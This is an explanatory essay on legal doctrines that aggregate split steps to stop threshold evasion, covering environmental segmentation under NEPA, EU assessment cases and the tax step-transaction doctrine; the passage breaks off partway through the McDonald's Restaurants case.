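# Legal doctrines that aggregate steps split to evade thresholds

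## Thresholds, splitting and the decision to count steps together

A threshold is a size, value or effect above which a law requires a review, a report or a tax. For example, a bank in the United States must normally report a cash deposit of $12,000 but not one of $8,000. Thresholds save the state and the public a lot of work. Their weakness is that a person can often divide one large act into several smaller ones that each stay below the threshold. This is called splitting, whatever the reason for it. Courts and agencies respond by aggregating the steps, which means treating them as one when deciding whether a threshold applies.

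Four fields of American law have well-developed rules on the subject. In environmental review, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before proceeding, which requires deciding whether several related works are one action. In tax, the step-transaction doctrine allows courts to tax a series of formally separate steps as the single transaction they amount to. In cash reporting, the Bank Secrecy Act requires financial institutions to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and federal law forbids structuring, which means arranging cash transactions to evade that requirement. In merger notification, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the federal antitrust agencies before completing large acquisitions, and it measures size by what the buyer will hold after the deal.

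### Why laws use thresholds

The law uses thresholds mainly because examining everything would be impractical. Fennell (2021), in *Sizing Up Categories*, describes legal categories in general as shortcuts that people need because tailoring a response to every case would take too many resources. A threshold is a very simple category that sorts cases by whether they fall above or below a number.

Companies reported 2,006 transactions to the two US agencies that review mergers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, in fiscal year 2025, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The agencies demanded further documents, the step that opens a full investigation, in 41 cases, or 2.1% of those in which they had the power to do so. Without a threshold, the same staff would also have to open a file on the sale of every small shop. The Australian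 Treasury (2024) describes a similar purpose for Australia's merger thresholds, which is to make sure the regulator hears about the mergers most likely to affect consumers if they turn out to be anti-competitive, at a low cost to business.

Even with a threshold, institutions can file more reports than anyone reads. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through the government's search portal, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

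The other reason is that a number gives people advance notice of where they stand. Zywicki (2026) criticizes thresholds in financial regulation in *Regulatory Tripwires*, but reports that their supporters value them for simplicity, transparency and ease of administration. A company that knows the figure can work out whether it would have to file before it signs a contract. Environmental review gives less notice because its central threshold, whether an action's effects are significant, is a matter of judgment.

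Staying below a threshold does not always make an act lawful. The antitrust laws apply to every merger, and a small deal is exempt only from the duty to notify. According to the FTC, only two of the 18 transactions the two agencies took action against in fiscal year 2025 were unreported. This is weak evidence that small deals are harmless, because the agencies learn of reported deals automatically but have to find the others themselves. In tax, by contrast, the threshold often determines liability itself, so a person below it owes nothing.

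The exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The government set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. By GAO's calculation, an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014. The Treasury is considering an increase and may also take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The merger threshold changes every year under a 2000 amendment, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). In February 2026 it rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million (Bracewell, *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*). Environmental review may also change. On 19 November 2026, the US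 Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure, though it was not yet law when Geman (2026) reported the vote in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*.

### Three steps of 40

Suppose a law requires review of any building work larger than 100 units, and a developer wants to build 120. Building them all at once would require review, but the developer can avoid it by building 40 a year for three years. The same buildings end up on the same land, and the developer has not broken the rule as written, because officials applied it to each year's work separately.

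The outcome depends on the unit of review, which is what officials measure against the threshold. If the unit is the building permit, the developer has three permits for 40 each, but if it is the site, the developer has one site with 120. Officials cannot apply the threshold of 100 until someone has chosen the unit, and everyday words do not settle that choice. The FTC notes, for instance, that a single merger may require more than one filing, so its count of "transactions" is not simply a count of mergers.

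Splitting is attractive because the legal burden jumps at the line. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, calls such a law "bumpy": a gradual change in the input sometimes changes the outcome dramatically and sometimes not at all. Under a "smooth" law, the outcome changes gradually too. A flat fee of 1% is smooth, and the developer's project would incur a total fee of 1.2 however it was divided. But a smooth law can still encourage splitting. If a tax rate rises gently with size, the total tax on three projects of 40 is lower than the tax on one of 120. Splitting is attractive whenever the burden on the whole is greater than the total burden on the parts. A threshold is the extreme case, since parts that fall below it carry no burden.

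None of this implies bad faith. The developer may have had money for only 40 units a year, or may have waited to see whether the first 40 found tenants. A shopkeeper who banks $4,000 every evening is depositing the day's takings. It therefore helps to use "splitting" as a neutral word for the division itself and to treat motive separately, since it matters under only some doctrines.

Counting the steps together also departs from how courts usually work. Courts generally refuse to combine claims, according to Porat and Posner in *Aggregation and law*. A plaintiff with two independent accusations, each too minor to justify a remedy, will usually lose even if the two together would justify one. Some doctrines do allow such combinations, but they need a justification that judging each claim separately does not.

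### Which steps belong together, and how to add them up

Any aggregation rule has to settle which steps belong together and how to add them up. These two questions are easy to confuse, and a rule can handle one well and the other badly.

The cash-reporting rule specifies both which transactions to count together and how to add them. As GAO describes it, a financial institution treats several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and if they total more than $10,000, in either cash in or cash out, during one business day. Deposits and withdrawals are added separately, so two deposits of $6,000 lead to a report, while a deposit of $6,000 and a withdrawal of $6,000 do not.

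Adding steps together is only one way to combine them. If the developer builds 40, demolishes 40 and builds 40 again, the total work is 120 but the net growth is only 40, and a rule has to specify which figure counts. Some quantities cannot simply be added. In an example from Porat and Posner, a plaintiff has two independent claims, each with a 0.4 probability of being valid. The probability that at least one is valid is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 0.64, which is less than the sum of the two but well over one half. Environmental effects can combine to more than their sum, as when three small clearings break up a forest that could have withstood any one of them.

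Five answers to the question of which steps belong together recur across the law.

The dependence test counts steps together when one could not or would not go ahead without another. For example, a road that stops at a river bank and the bridge that continues it count as one project. A project has independent utility if it would be worth building even without the related projects, and that is a reason to review it separately.

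The plan test counts steps together if someone meant them from the start to reach one result. It would count the blocks of 40 together if a drawing from the first year showed all 120, even if each block would be useful alone.

The purpose test counts steps together, or penalizes them, if someone divided them to avoid the threshold. A developer who split a project because money ran short passes the test, but one who chose 40 because the limit was 100 fails it.

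Common control within a period is the most mechanical of the five. Under automatic aggregation, officials add up all steps the same person takes within a set period, called the look-back window, whatever their purpose. If the developer builds a block every fifteen months, officials count all 120 units under a three-year window but never more than 40 under a one-year window.

A test based on total change from a baseline does not require any link between the steps. The reviewer sets an earlier state as the baseline and compares the present with it. If a site had 200 units at the baseline and has 320 now, the change is 120, regardless of who built them or why.

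The answers require different evidence. Dependence can be shown largely from facts about the works themselves. Plan and purpose require proof of what someone intended, which a careful person will not have written down. Automatic aggregation and baselines require only records, but these must cover steps that were too small to report when they happened, which is costly. One large bank told GAO that it collects details of anyone handing over $500 or more in cash, because it interprets the aggregation rules as requiring this. Three other large banks interpret the same rules differently and collect no details of that person below $10,000.

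Real rules also combine these elements and add exceptions. Grime and Lukic, in *Merger Control 2026*, describe an Australian rule that adds up a buyer's acquisitions in the same or substitutable sectors over three years. This rule combines common control, a time period and a condition about subject matter. *About thresholds and exemptions*, from the Australian competition regulator (ACCC), lists earlier purchases that are left out of the total, including most acquisitions that the buyer has already notified, assets that it no longer holds, and acquisitions with Australian revenue below $2 million. The last exception spares buyers from tracking trivial deals, but it also puts a second, lower threshold inside the rule against splitting, so ten earlier purchases with revenue of $1.9 million each would add nothing to the total.

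### The two errors

An aggregation rule can err by joining separate steps (over-aggregation) or by missing steps that belong together (under-aggregation). A rule that counted everything a developer ever built as one project would never miss a split project, but it would also require full review of a garden shed because the same developer had built an office block across town. A narrower rule would avoid that review but miss some split projects.

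Both under-aggregation and over-aggregation occur in cash reporting. The Treasury added the aggregation requirement in 1987 because customers were dividing transactions to avoid reports. The requirement now produces some reports too large to be of much use. One bank told GAO about reports with more than 750 parties, and federal officials said that large consolidated reports may combine unrelated transactions, which makes it hard for investigators to trace the money.

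Whether it is worse to review a step needlessly or to miss one depends on what happens when a step escapes review. According to the FTC, before 1976 companies often completed mergers before the antitrust agencies had time to examine them, and courts were often unwilling to take a completed merger apart, so the harm to consumers could continue indefinitely. When an act is that hard to undo, a fair amount of needless review is reasonable. The case is weaker for a daily cash report that investigators will probably never open.

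### Splitting, shrinking and relabelling

Aggregation is a remedy for splitting only, and there are at least two other ways to stay below a threshold.

One way to stay under a threshold is to do less. A developer who builds 99 units and stops avoids review but has also built less, and there is no further step to count. Whether this is desirable depends on the law's aim. An environmental rule may be meant to produce smaller factories, but a firm's refusal to hire is harder to see as a success. A speaker in Canada's Parliament raised this objection in remarks published on openparliament.ca, saying that thresholds based on the number of employees give businesses a reason to stay small.

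A person can also relabel the act, by presenting it as something that the law does not cover. The developer builds all 120 units at once and calls the work "maintenance", which needs no review. Merger law has boundaries of this type too, since it exempts certain classes of acquisition regardless of their value. Adding up steps is no help here, because there is only one step and its size is not in dispute. The remedy lies in how the law defines its categories. Fennell suggests that people have less reason to manipulate a category when membership brings offsetting consequences, as it would if work labelled "maintenance" lost a subsidy for new construction. (Fennell also uses the word "splitting", but for dividing categories more finely, which is a different thing from dividing an act.)

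The three can look alike from the outside. About 25,000 people a year in the United Kingdom sell assets with gains just below the annual tax-free amount, according to Tax Adviser, a British professional magazine. Some may be spreading one sale over several years, which is splitting. Others appear to be managing their portfolios to use up each year's allowance without cashing them in. A cluster of cases just under a threshold is evidence that people respond to it, but it doesn't distinguish splitting from the other responses.

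Some arrangements also mix splitting with a change of legal form. The Durbin Amendment, an American law, limits the debit-card fees of banks with assets of $10 billion or more. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank critical of such cutoffs, describes in *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* how a financial technology company can avoid the limit by spreading its customers' deposits over several partner banks that each stay below $10 billion. A chartered bank that served the same customers itself would face the limit. Adding up the assets of each bank's owner would not catch the arrangement if the partner banks have different owners. A regulator would have to review the company that places the deposits rather than each bank.

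## Steps that depend on each other: segmentation in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the human environment. The statement sets out the likely effects and compares the proposal with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. A private project comes under the act when it needs a federal permit or federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the review is purely procedural, so an agency that has properly studied a project's harm may still approve it.

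Most federal actions never get a full statement. Agencies exempt routine kinds of work, and in doubtful cases they write a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether the effects would be significant. The difference in effort can be large. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, wrote 576 pages on a 32-mile pipeline in Tennessee and 5,078 on a gas export project in Alaska, according to Judge Walker in *Sierra Club and Appalachian Voices v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025).

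A developer can save a lot of time by dividing a project into parts that each look minor or fit an exemption. Once the first part is built, officials reviewing the second can no longer consider another site for the whole project, and the money already spent becomes a reason to finish. Agencies are also tempted to split projects, because some of them review projects they want to build themselves.

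Environmental lawyers call the practice segmentation. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, define it as dividing one project into smaller ones to artificially minimize the expected effects. Courts have looked at whether the parts depend on each other, and have mostly not looked for the bad motive that this definition suggests.

### Connected actions and independent utility

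For most of NEPA's history, the main rules on segmentation came from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. Its 1978 regulations told agencies to discuss "connected actions" in a single impact statement and recognized three kinds. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another that might need its own impact statement, as when a new dam will flood a highway that the government must then move. They were also connected if one could not or would not proceed unless the other happened earlier or at the same time, as with a mine that needs a new power line. Finally, they were connected if they were interdependent parts of a larger action and relied on it for their justification, as with the two halves of a bridge.

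Two steps may depend on each other, or only one may depend on the other. The mine needs the power line, but the line may have plenty of other customers. By contrast, neither half of the bridge is worth building alone. The regulations covered both situations, and the difference matters in hard cases.

A separate provision required officials to judge the significance of an action as a whole. An agency could not avoid a finding of significance by calling the action temporary or by breaking it into small component parts.

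Roads need a more specific rule because every road depends on other roads, so a strict dependence test would treat a village bypass and the national network as one project. The federal highway rule, which Kranz and Perls cite as an example of an agency's own ban on segmentation, sets three conditions for reviewing a stretch of road separately. The stretch must connect logical end points and be long enough for a broad study of its environmental effects. It must have independent utility, meaning it would be usable and a reasonable expense even if nothing else in the area were improved. It must also leave open the alternatives for other foreseeable improvements.

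That last condition covers a problem that independent utility misses. A new road that stops at the edge of a park may be useful to everyone who lives along it, but the next stretch can only go through the park.

### A logging road and a gas pipeline

*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) is the standard example of two steps that each depend on the other. The US Forest Service planned a gravel road in Idaho's Nezperce National Forest. It wrote an environmental assessment of the road, found no significant effect and decided against an impact statement. It then assessed and approved timber sales one at a time in the area the road would open. No document covered the road and the logging together, although both could wash sediment into the Salmon River. Landowners, outfitters and conservation groups sued.

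The appeals court held that the road and the sales were connected actions. Loggers needed the road to reach the timber, and the Forest Service would not have built it without timber to sell. The evidence came from the agency's own papers, which described a logging road, gave access to timber as the reason for it, and counted the timber as the benefit when weighing the costs. The agency mentioned other uses for the road but did not claim that they would justify building it.

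The Forest Service also argued that the sales were too uncertain to study. The court answered that if they were certain enough to justify the road, they were certain enough to review with it. This reasoning is useful well beyond forestry because it stops an applicant from using a later step to justify the first one, then calling the later step too speculative to review. The court was also concerned that once the government had paid for the road, it could recover most of its money only by selling timber, which would have favored approving the logging in a later review.

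The facts of *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014) were less clear-cut. Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded one leg of its system in Pennsylvania and New Jersey through four projects within a few years. The disputed project added about 40 miles of pipe in stretches that filled gaps between earlier ones. FERC reviewed it separately and found no significant effect. FERC considered the projects separate because each served its own customers under its own contracts.

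The appeals court disagreed. The upgrades lay end to end on a single line, gas flowed through all of them, and no logical end point divided one from the next. They also overlapped in time, since FERC was considering the later upgrade while the company was still building an earlier one. In *Gas Transmission Northwest, L.L.C. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Stewart (2025) later summarized the resulting test as the degree of physical and functional interdependence and overlap in time.

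This decision goes further than *Thomas*. An early upgrade could have carried gas for its own customers even if the company had never built the last one, so in that sense it was useful alone. The court still treated the upgrades as one project because of how the finished line worked. Timing also mattered a lot, and a company that had waited ten years between upgrades would have had a much better case.

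### Coal mines and a subway

Several projects do not count as one just because they share a region and an industry. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted a single impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. The Interior Department had studied its national coal program and was studying individual mines, but it had no plan for the region. An appeals court had halted four mining plans. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the act requires a statement on a proposal and that nobody had proposed a regional program.

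In a passage that Kranz and Perls quote, the Court also held that an agency must consider several proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a cumulative or synergistic effect on a region. This rule applies even if the mines do not depend on each other, but it covers only actual proposals, so an opponent who suspects that a series of applications is coming cannot use *Kleppe* until they arrive. The Court left the agency to decide how large an area to study.

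In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), opponents' segmentation claim failed because the first section of a subway had independent utility. Los Angeles had planned a subway of more than 18 miles, but federal money was short, so officials decided to begin with about four miles through the center of the city. The appeals court found that this section had sensible end points and would be useful to passengers even if the city never extended it. Building it also did not commit the government to paying for the rest.

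The result is easy to accept because the officials had divided the line for budget reasons and had already published an impact statement on the longer route in 1983. The legal test did not depend on either fact, so a city that had never studied the whole line could have made the same argument about the first four miles.

### The repeal and the Seven County decision

Both foundations of this law changed in 2025. In February the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the provisions on connected actions, effective in April. It finalized the repeal in January 2026, according to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O’Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026).

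On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, prepared an impact statement and technical reports of more than 3,600 pages, according to *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner. The Board noted the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible but did not analyze them in detail. An appeals court set aside the Board's approval, partly because expanding oil production was the railway's undisputed purpose.

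The Supreme Court reversed 8 to 0. Five justices joined an opinion holding that courts must give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of a review, as long as their choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The opinion also held that an agency does not have to study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review, especially if it has no power to regulate them. The other three justices relied on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry.

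The dispute in *Seven County* was over oil wells and refineries that other companies would run, not a railway divided into pieces. The reasoning still affects segmentation, because the majority held that a court may not order an agency to study a separate project merely because that project would not happen but for the one under review. The dependence test relies largely on this kind of but-for connection, as in *Thomas*, where the timber sales would not have happened but for the road.

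*Thomas* may well survive on its facts, since the Forest Service controlled both the road and the sales, and both were in the same place. But dependence alone is probably no longer enough for a court to join two projects against an agency's wishes.

The majority recognized an intermediate category. It contrasted housing that might someday be built near a project with housing built next door to a ski resort at the same time, which could be related closely enough to count as part of the same project. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) traces the example to *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), where the Court endorsed a review that covered development around a proposed ski area. The example fits awkwardly with the rest of the opinion because the majority described the exception as a single project within the agency's authority, but the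 development in *Robertson* would have stood on private land that the Forest Service did not control.

Even in this gray area, a court must accept any reasonable and "manageable" line that the agency draws. According to Kranz and Perls, whether an agency has authority over another project is a question of law, which courts decide for themselves, while how far a project extends and whether another is separate from it are questions of fact, on which courts will defer to the agency. Kranz and Perls warn that the decision may therefore blur the boundary between separate projects and unlawful segmentation. The agency now mostly chooses the unit of review, including when it is also the builder.

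### Which rules survive

Now that the general regulations are gone, a ban on segmentation has to come from the statute or from an agency's own procedures. The highway rule on logical end points and independent utility was still in effect in June 2025, when Kranz and Perls cited it. Many other agencies were then rewriting their rules. The Council had told them to use its 2020 regulations as a model, which kept a provision on connected actions, so an agency that copies the model will keep the concept too.

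The same guidance pushes agencies to study fewer effects and to avoid the concept of "cumulative" effects. FERC cut back its cumulative reviews in June 2026, and its chair cited the Supreme Court's decision (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). Protection against segmentation will therefore probably vary by agency.

The appeals courts have not yet decided how the repeal affects connected actions. In the Tennessee pipeline case, both sides agreed that the regulations in force at the time of FERC's decision applied. In *Gas Transmission Northwest*, nobody raised the repeal, so Stewart assumed that FERC still had to consider connected actions. A challenge to an approval made under the new procedures will have to rest on other grounds.

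### How courts have ruled since

Danko and colleagues found four segmentation claims among the NEPA appeals of 2025, one decided before *Seven County* and three after it. The agencies won all four. They also won about 92% of all NEPA appeals that followed the decision, compared with 71% for the year as a whole. These figures are consistent with a large shift but do not establish one, because they come from only 32 appeals, about a dozen of them after the ruling, and agencies were already winning most cases before it. Agencies have also won all 18 NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has heard.

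The reasoning in the opinions is better evidence. O'Connor and colleagues report that courts have extended the new deference from full impact statements to the shorter environmental assessments, and that one appeals court thought it had "even greater force" there. Segmenting a project usually produces assessments rather than statements, so the documents that opponents most need to challenge are now among the hardest to overturn.

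Walker's opinion on the Tennessee pipeline is the clearest sign of the change. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, planned to replace a coal-fired unit with a gas turbine and promised to buy the pipeline's entire capacity for 20 years. The pipeline was meant to supply the turbine, which could not run without gas. The Sierra Club argued that FERC should have reviewed the pipeline and turbine as connected actions. Walker held that they were not legally connected, because FERC does not regulate power plants.

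One of the three judges declined to join that part of the opinion. The whole panel agreed that any error was harmless because the TVA had studied the plant and the pipeline together in its own 1,662-page statement. But the rule in the opinion would apply even if no other agency had reviewed the two together.

The D.C. Circuit (2025) had ruled on a similar division two months earlier, in a case about a gas pipeline that ONEOK planned to build in Texas. FERC's permit covered only a short stretch at the Mexican border, and the state regulated the rest. The court refused to make FERC study the state-regulated part. NEPA binds only federal agencies, so here there was no equivalent of the TVA to study that part instead.

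Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that agencies can now replace physical segmentation with "jurisdictional segmentation", in which they leave out the part of a project that another body regulates instead of cutting the project into short stretches. The two pipeline cases support that description, although in both the division came from statutes that split authority between regulators, not from the agencies. The majority in *Seven County* assumed that other agencies would review the excluded projects. Kranz and Perls object that the majority gave no evidence for this and that Congress and the agencies are exempting more projects from review.

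Other rulings are weaker evidence than they seem. The Ninth Circuit's *AZ Mining Reform Coal. v. U.S. Forest Serv.* (2026) relied on the ski-resort contrast when it rejected a claim about a copper mine in Arizona and a 275-square-mile housing development that would draw on the same groundwater. Neither project depended on the other, so a claim that they were connected would have been weak under the 1978 regulations too. The Forest Service had also modeled water use for the part of the development with a proven water supply and described the rest in general terms.

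Shortly before *Seven County*, an appeals court was stricter about a project that the Forest Service had divided for an innocent reason. The agency was planning thinning and logging in a forest in Washington State when a wildfire burned part of the area. It moved the burned land into a second project and approved the first, now 69% smaller. According to Danko and colleagues, the court accepted the division but sent the assessment back because the agency had not considered the combined effects of the two projects. A reviewer can thus leave steps separate and still count their effects together. The repeal and the new deference have weakened this approach most.

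### Split projects in European law

The European Court of Justice has dealt with the same problem under a 1985 directive on environmental assessment. The directive always requires assessment of certain large projects, but it lets member states set thresholds for a second list. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the European Commission objected to Irish thresholds based on size alone. For example, Ireland required an assessment of peat extraction only above 50 hectares and had made no provision for several smaller sites that together did the same damage.

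The Court held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion. A state may not set thresholds that exempt all projects of a certain type from assessment when, taken together, they are likely to have significant effects. It must also ensure that developers cannot defeat the directive by splitting projects. The Commission did not have to prove that any Irish developer had done so on purpose. The fault lay in the design of the threshold, whereas an American lawsuit might challenge one agency's review of one road.

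Later cases applied the principle to individual works. In *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01), Spain had not assessed a 13.2-kilometer section of railway on the line between Valencia and Tarragona. The Court treated the section as part of the long-distance line, because otherwise a government could avoid assessing any long railway by approving it in short lengths. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA* (C-142/07), the city of Madrid had divided works on its M-30 ring road into separate projects, and the Court told the Spanish judges to consider the projects' cumulative effect.

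*Umweltanwalt von Kärnten* (C-205/08), a case about a planned power line between Italy and Austria, contrasts most sharply with *Seven County*. The directive required an assessment of high-voltage lines longer than 15 kilometers, but only about 7.4 kilometers of this line lay in Austria. The Court held that Austria had to measure the whole line, including the part beyond its border. Under this approach, the part of a project outside an authority's jurisdiction still counts, whereas American courts now treat the limit on jurisdiction as a reason to leave that part out.

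The difference is partly due to the two laws. The directive binds both Italy and Austria, so each can expect the other to cooperate in an assessment, while NEPA imposes its duty on one federal agency at a time. The European approach also has a weakness. The Court considers whether significant effects would escape assessment, but it has not given a general test for deciding which projects to take together. A railway, a ring road and a power line are easy cases because their sections clearly connect. Scattered peat sites are harder, and the Irish judgment does not specify how close in time or place they must be to count together.

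### Two useful phases in one plan

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, who needs a review above 100 units, includes two blocks of 60 in the first plan. Each block would pay for itself without the other. Under the dependence test, these are two projects and neither needs a review, even though the developer always intended to build 120 units.

One reason to accept that result is that the second block may never be built, and a study of it would then be wasted. Another is that if having a plan triggers review, developers have a reason to avoid planning ahead, or at least to avoid writing their plans down. But the best time to consider another site or a smaller scheme is before the first block goes up. Independent utility is also easy to claim, since almost any piece of a project has some use, so some courts have required the utility to be substantial.

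The pipeline in *Gas Transmission Northwest* comes close to this situation. In November 2019 the company told investors about a project to increase the capacity of its line from western Canada to the Pacific Northwest and California. Four months later it notified FERC that it would replace three compressors from the early 1970s. Replacements are generally exempt from environmental review if they have about the same capacity as the old equipment. The company chose machines with roughly 6,000 more horsepower and installed controls to limit them to the old horsepower. FERC confirmed the exemption in a one-page report for each compressor.

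The new compressors entered service in October and November 2021. That October, the company also applied to expand capacity at the same three stations, partly by lifting the controls. It put the cost of the expansion at $75.1 million, leaving out the $251 million it had spent on the compressors. The replacements made up about 77% of the combined cost, much as the company had told investors in 2019. FERC wrote an impact statement on the expansion but excluded the replacements, reasoning that they were not connected actions.

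The replacements had independent utility, because the old compressors were about 50 years old and becoming unreliable. The expansion, however, depended on the replacements, because it used the extra power of the new machines. This one-way dependence should have been enough to connect the two phases under the second category in the 1978 regulations, since the expansion could not proceed as designed unless the replacements came first. A plan test would have connected them even more easily, because of the announcement to investors.

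Stewart upheld FERC's decision. FERC had followed its settled policy of exempting replacements, and after *Seven County* that was a reasonable place to draw the line. When the opponents pointed out that FERC had acknowledged that the two phases depended on each other, Stewart replied "True enough" and held that the matter could not be decided on but-for causation.

That ruling may have caused only modest environmental harm, because the replacement work took place on sites FERC had already reviewed and the later statement covered the expansion. Opponents mainly lost the chance to have FERC compare alternatives to the whole scheme before the company bought the larger compressors.

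The same opinion reached a different conclusion about who should pay for the expansion. The company wanted an advance presumption that it could charge the costs to all its customers, including those who would get none of the new capacity. FERC refused, partly because the expansion would use some of the replacements' capacity, and Stewart agreed. A smaller model would have met virtually all of the existing customers' needs while adding only about 1,600 horsepower. Stewart allowed that the company might have a good reason for the larger machines, but it would have to give that reason at a later rate hearing.

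Stewart also refused to reconsider the original exemption, holding that the states opposing the project should have challenged it directly. But the company gave notice of the replacements in 2020, more than a year before it applied to expand the pipeline.

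## Steps in one plan: the step-transaction doctrine in tax law

In a tax case, the company's announcement to investors could be the most important document, though it did not change how FERC reviewed the compressors. Since the 1930s, American courts have treated separate steps as one transaction for tax purposes when they were part of one plan, even if each step was legally valid.

The line of cases starts with *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company that held shares in another business, and she wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company six days after creating it, which passed the shares to her. She then sold them and claimed the lower tax rate on capital gains.

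These steps matched the wording of a statute that let companies reorganize without immediate tax. The Supreme Court agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but held that this was not a reorganization, because the new company never did any business and nobody meant it to. In *Attacking Tax Shelters*, Grossberg (2018) traces several modern tax doctrines to *Gregory* and observes that the early opinions did not clearly separate them.

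The Supreme Court gave its standard statement of the step-transaction doctrine in *Commissioner v. Clark* (1989). Formally distinct steps in an integrated transaction may not be considered apart from the whole, so tax liability rests on "a realistic view of the entire transaction". Donald Clark had sold his company through a merger for shares in the buyer and $3.25 million in cash. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to tax the cash as a dividend, as if his company had paid it before the merger. The Court treated the payment as part of the merger, and therefore as a capital gain. The doctrine helped the taxpayer in this case, which happens more often than its reputation for preventing tax avoidance suggests.

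Tax law needs some rule for combining steps because it measures income year by year, while business dealings often have no clear beginning or end. The time between events is a poor guide on its own to whether they belong together. Grossberg cites one case in which a court combined events five years apart and another in which a court treated events 30 minutes apart as separate.

### The three tests

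Courts use three tests to decide whether to join steps, and meeting any one of them is enough.

Under the binding commitment test, a court joins a first step to later ones only if, when the parties took the first step, they were legally bound to take the later ones. The leading case is *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific, a telephone company, was moving its Northwest business into a new company. Pacific's shareholders could receive the new shares free of tax only if Pacific distributed at least 80% of them. It distributed about 57% in 1961 and the other 43% in 1963, and the shareholders asked the courts to add the two together. The Supreme Court refused because in 1961 Pacific expected to make the second distribution but had not bound itself to make it. If an expectation had been enough, nobody could have settled the tax on the 1961 distribution until Pacific decided what to do with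 the remaining shares.

The shareholders in *Gordon* argued for aggregation because they needed to reach a minimum threshold. A strict test for joining steps can therefore raise or lower someone's tax.

Under the interdependence test, a court joins steps if, on a reasonable reading of the objective facts, the legal relations that one step created would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series". In *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948), investors put the assets of a failed car maker into a new company in exchange for its stock. Such an exchange is tax-free if the people making it control at least 80% of the company immediately afterward. The investors met this requirement, but they later gave some of their stock to the underwriters who had sold other shares to the public. The Tax Court treated the two steps separately because the new company was worth forming even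 if the arrangement with the underwriters failed.

Grossberg gives an example under the same 80% rule. George owns property that cost $10 and is now worth $100. He transfers it to a new company for all 100 of its shares, and ten days later sells 40 of them to Isabella for $40. If the steps count as separate, the transfer is tax-free and George has a $36 gain on the sale. If they count as one transaction, George ends up with only 60% of the company, misses the threshold and has a taxable gain of $90.

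Under the end result test, a court joins steps that were "component parts of a single transaction intended from the outset" to reach the final result. The standard source is *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969). In September 1959 Minute Maid, a juice company, agreed to buy a coffee producer called Tenco for about $11.3 million, just over half of it in its own stock. It merged Tenco into itself the following spring. King Enterprises, one of Tenco's 11 shareholders, argued that the purchase and merger were a single reorganization, so the stock it received should not be taxed immediately. The IRS replied that Minute Maid had never been obliged to merge the companies. The court joined the steps anyway, inferring from the timing that Minute Maid had intended the merger all along.

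The end result test is the plan test described earlier, and the interdependence test is a version of the dependence test. The binding commitment test also requires a plan, but only a legal obligation counts as proof of one.

In *King Enterprises*, an intended merger affected the tax treatment of Tenco's shareholders, although the record contained no direct testimony that they knew it was coming. Jeffrey Kwall and Kristina Maynard, whose criticism Grossberg summarizes, object that one party's tax should not depend on a later act it neither knew about nor should have expected. They also point out that the two sides reported the deal inconsistently. King treated it as a reorganization and postponed its tax, while Minute Maid treated it as a purchase and gained larger deductions.

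### Two restaurant deals

The choice of test can decide a case. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), McDonald's bought out a group of franchise owners with whom it had fallen out. The owners wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in stock for accounting reasons. They agreed on 361,235 McDonald's shares that the owners could not yet sell to the public, and a right to have those shares registered for sale. The merger took place in April 1973, and the owners sold nearly all the stock that autumn.

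A merger is a tax-free reorganization only if the sellers keep a substantial stake in the buyer. In a tax-free reorganization, the buyer takes over the sellers' old cost for the assets, which usually means smaller depreciation deductions. McDonald's therefore wanted the court to treat the merger and the stock sale as one cash purchase, while the IRS wanted them treated separately.

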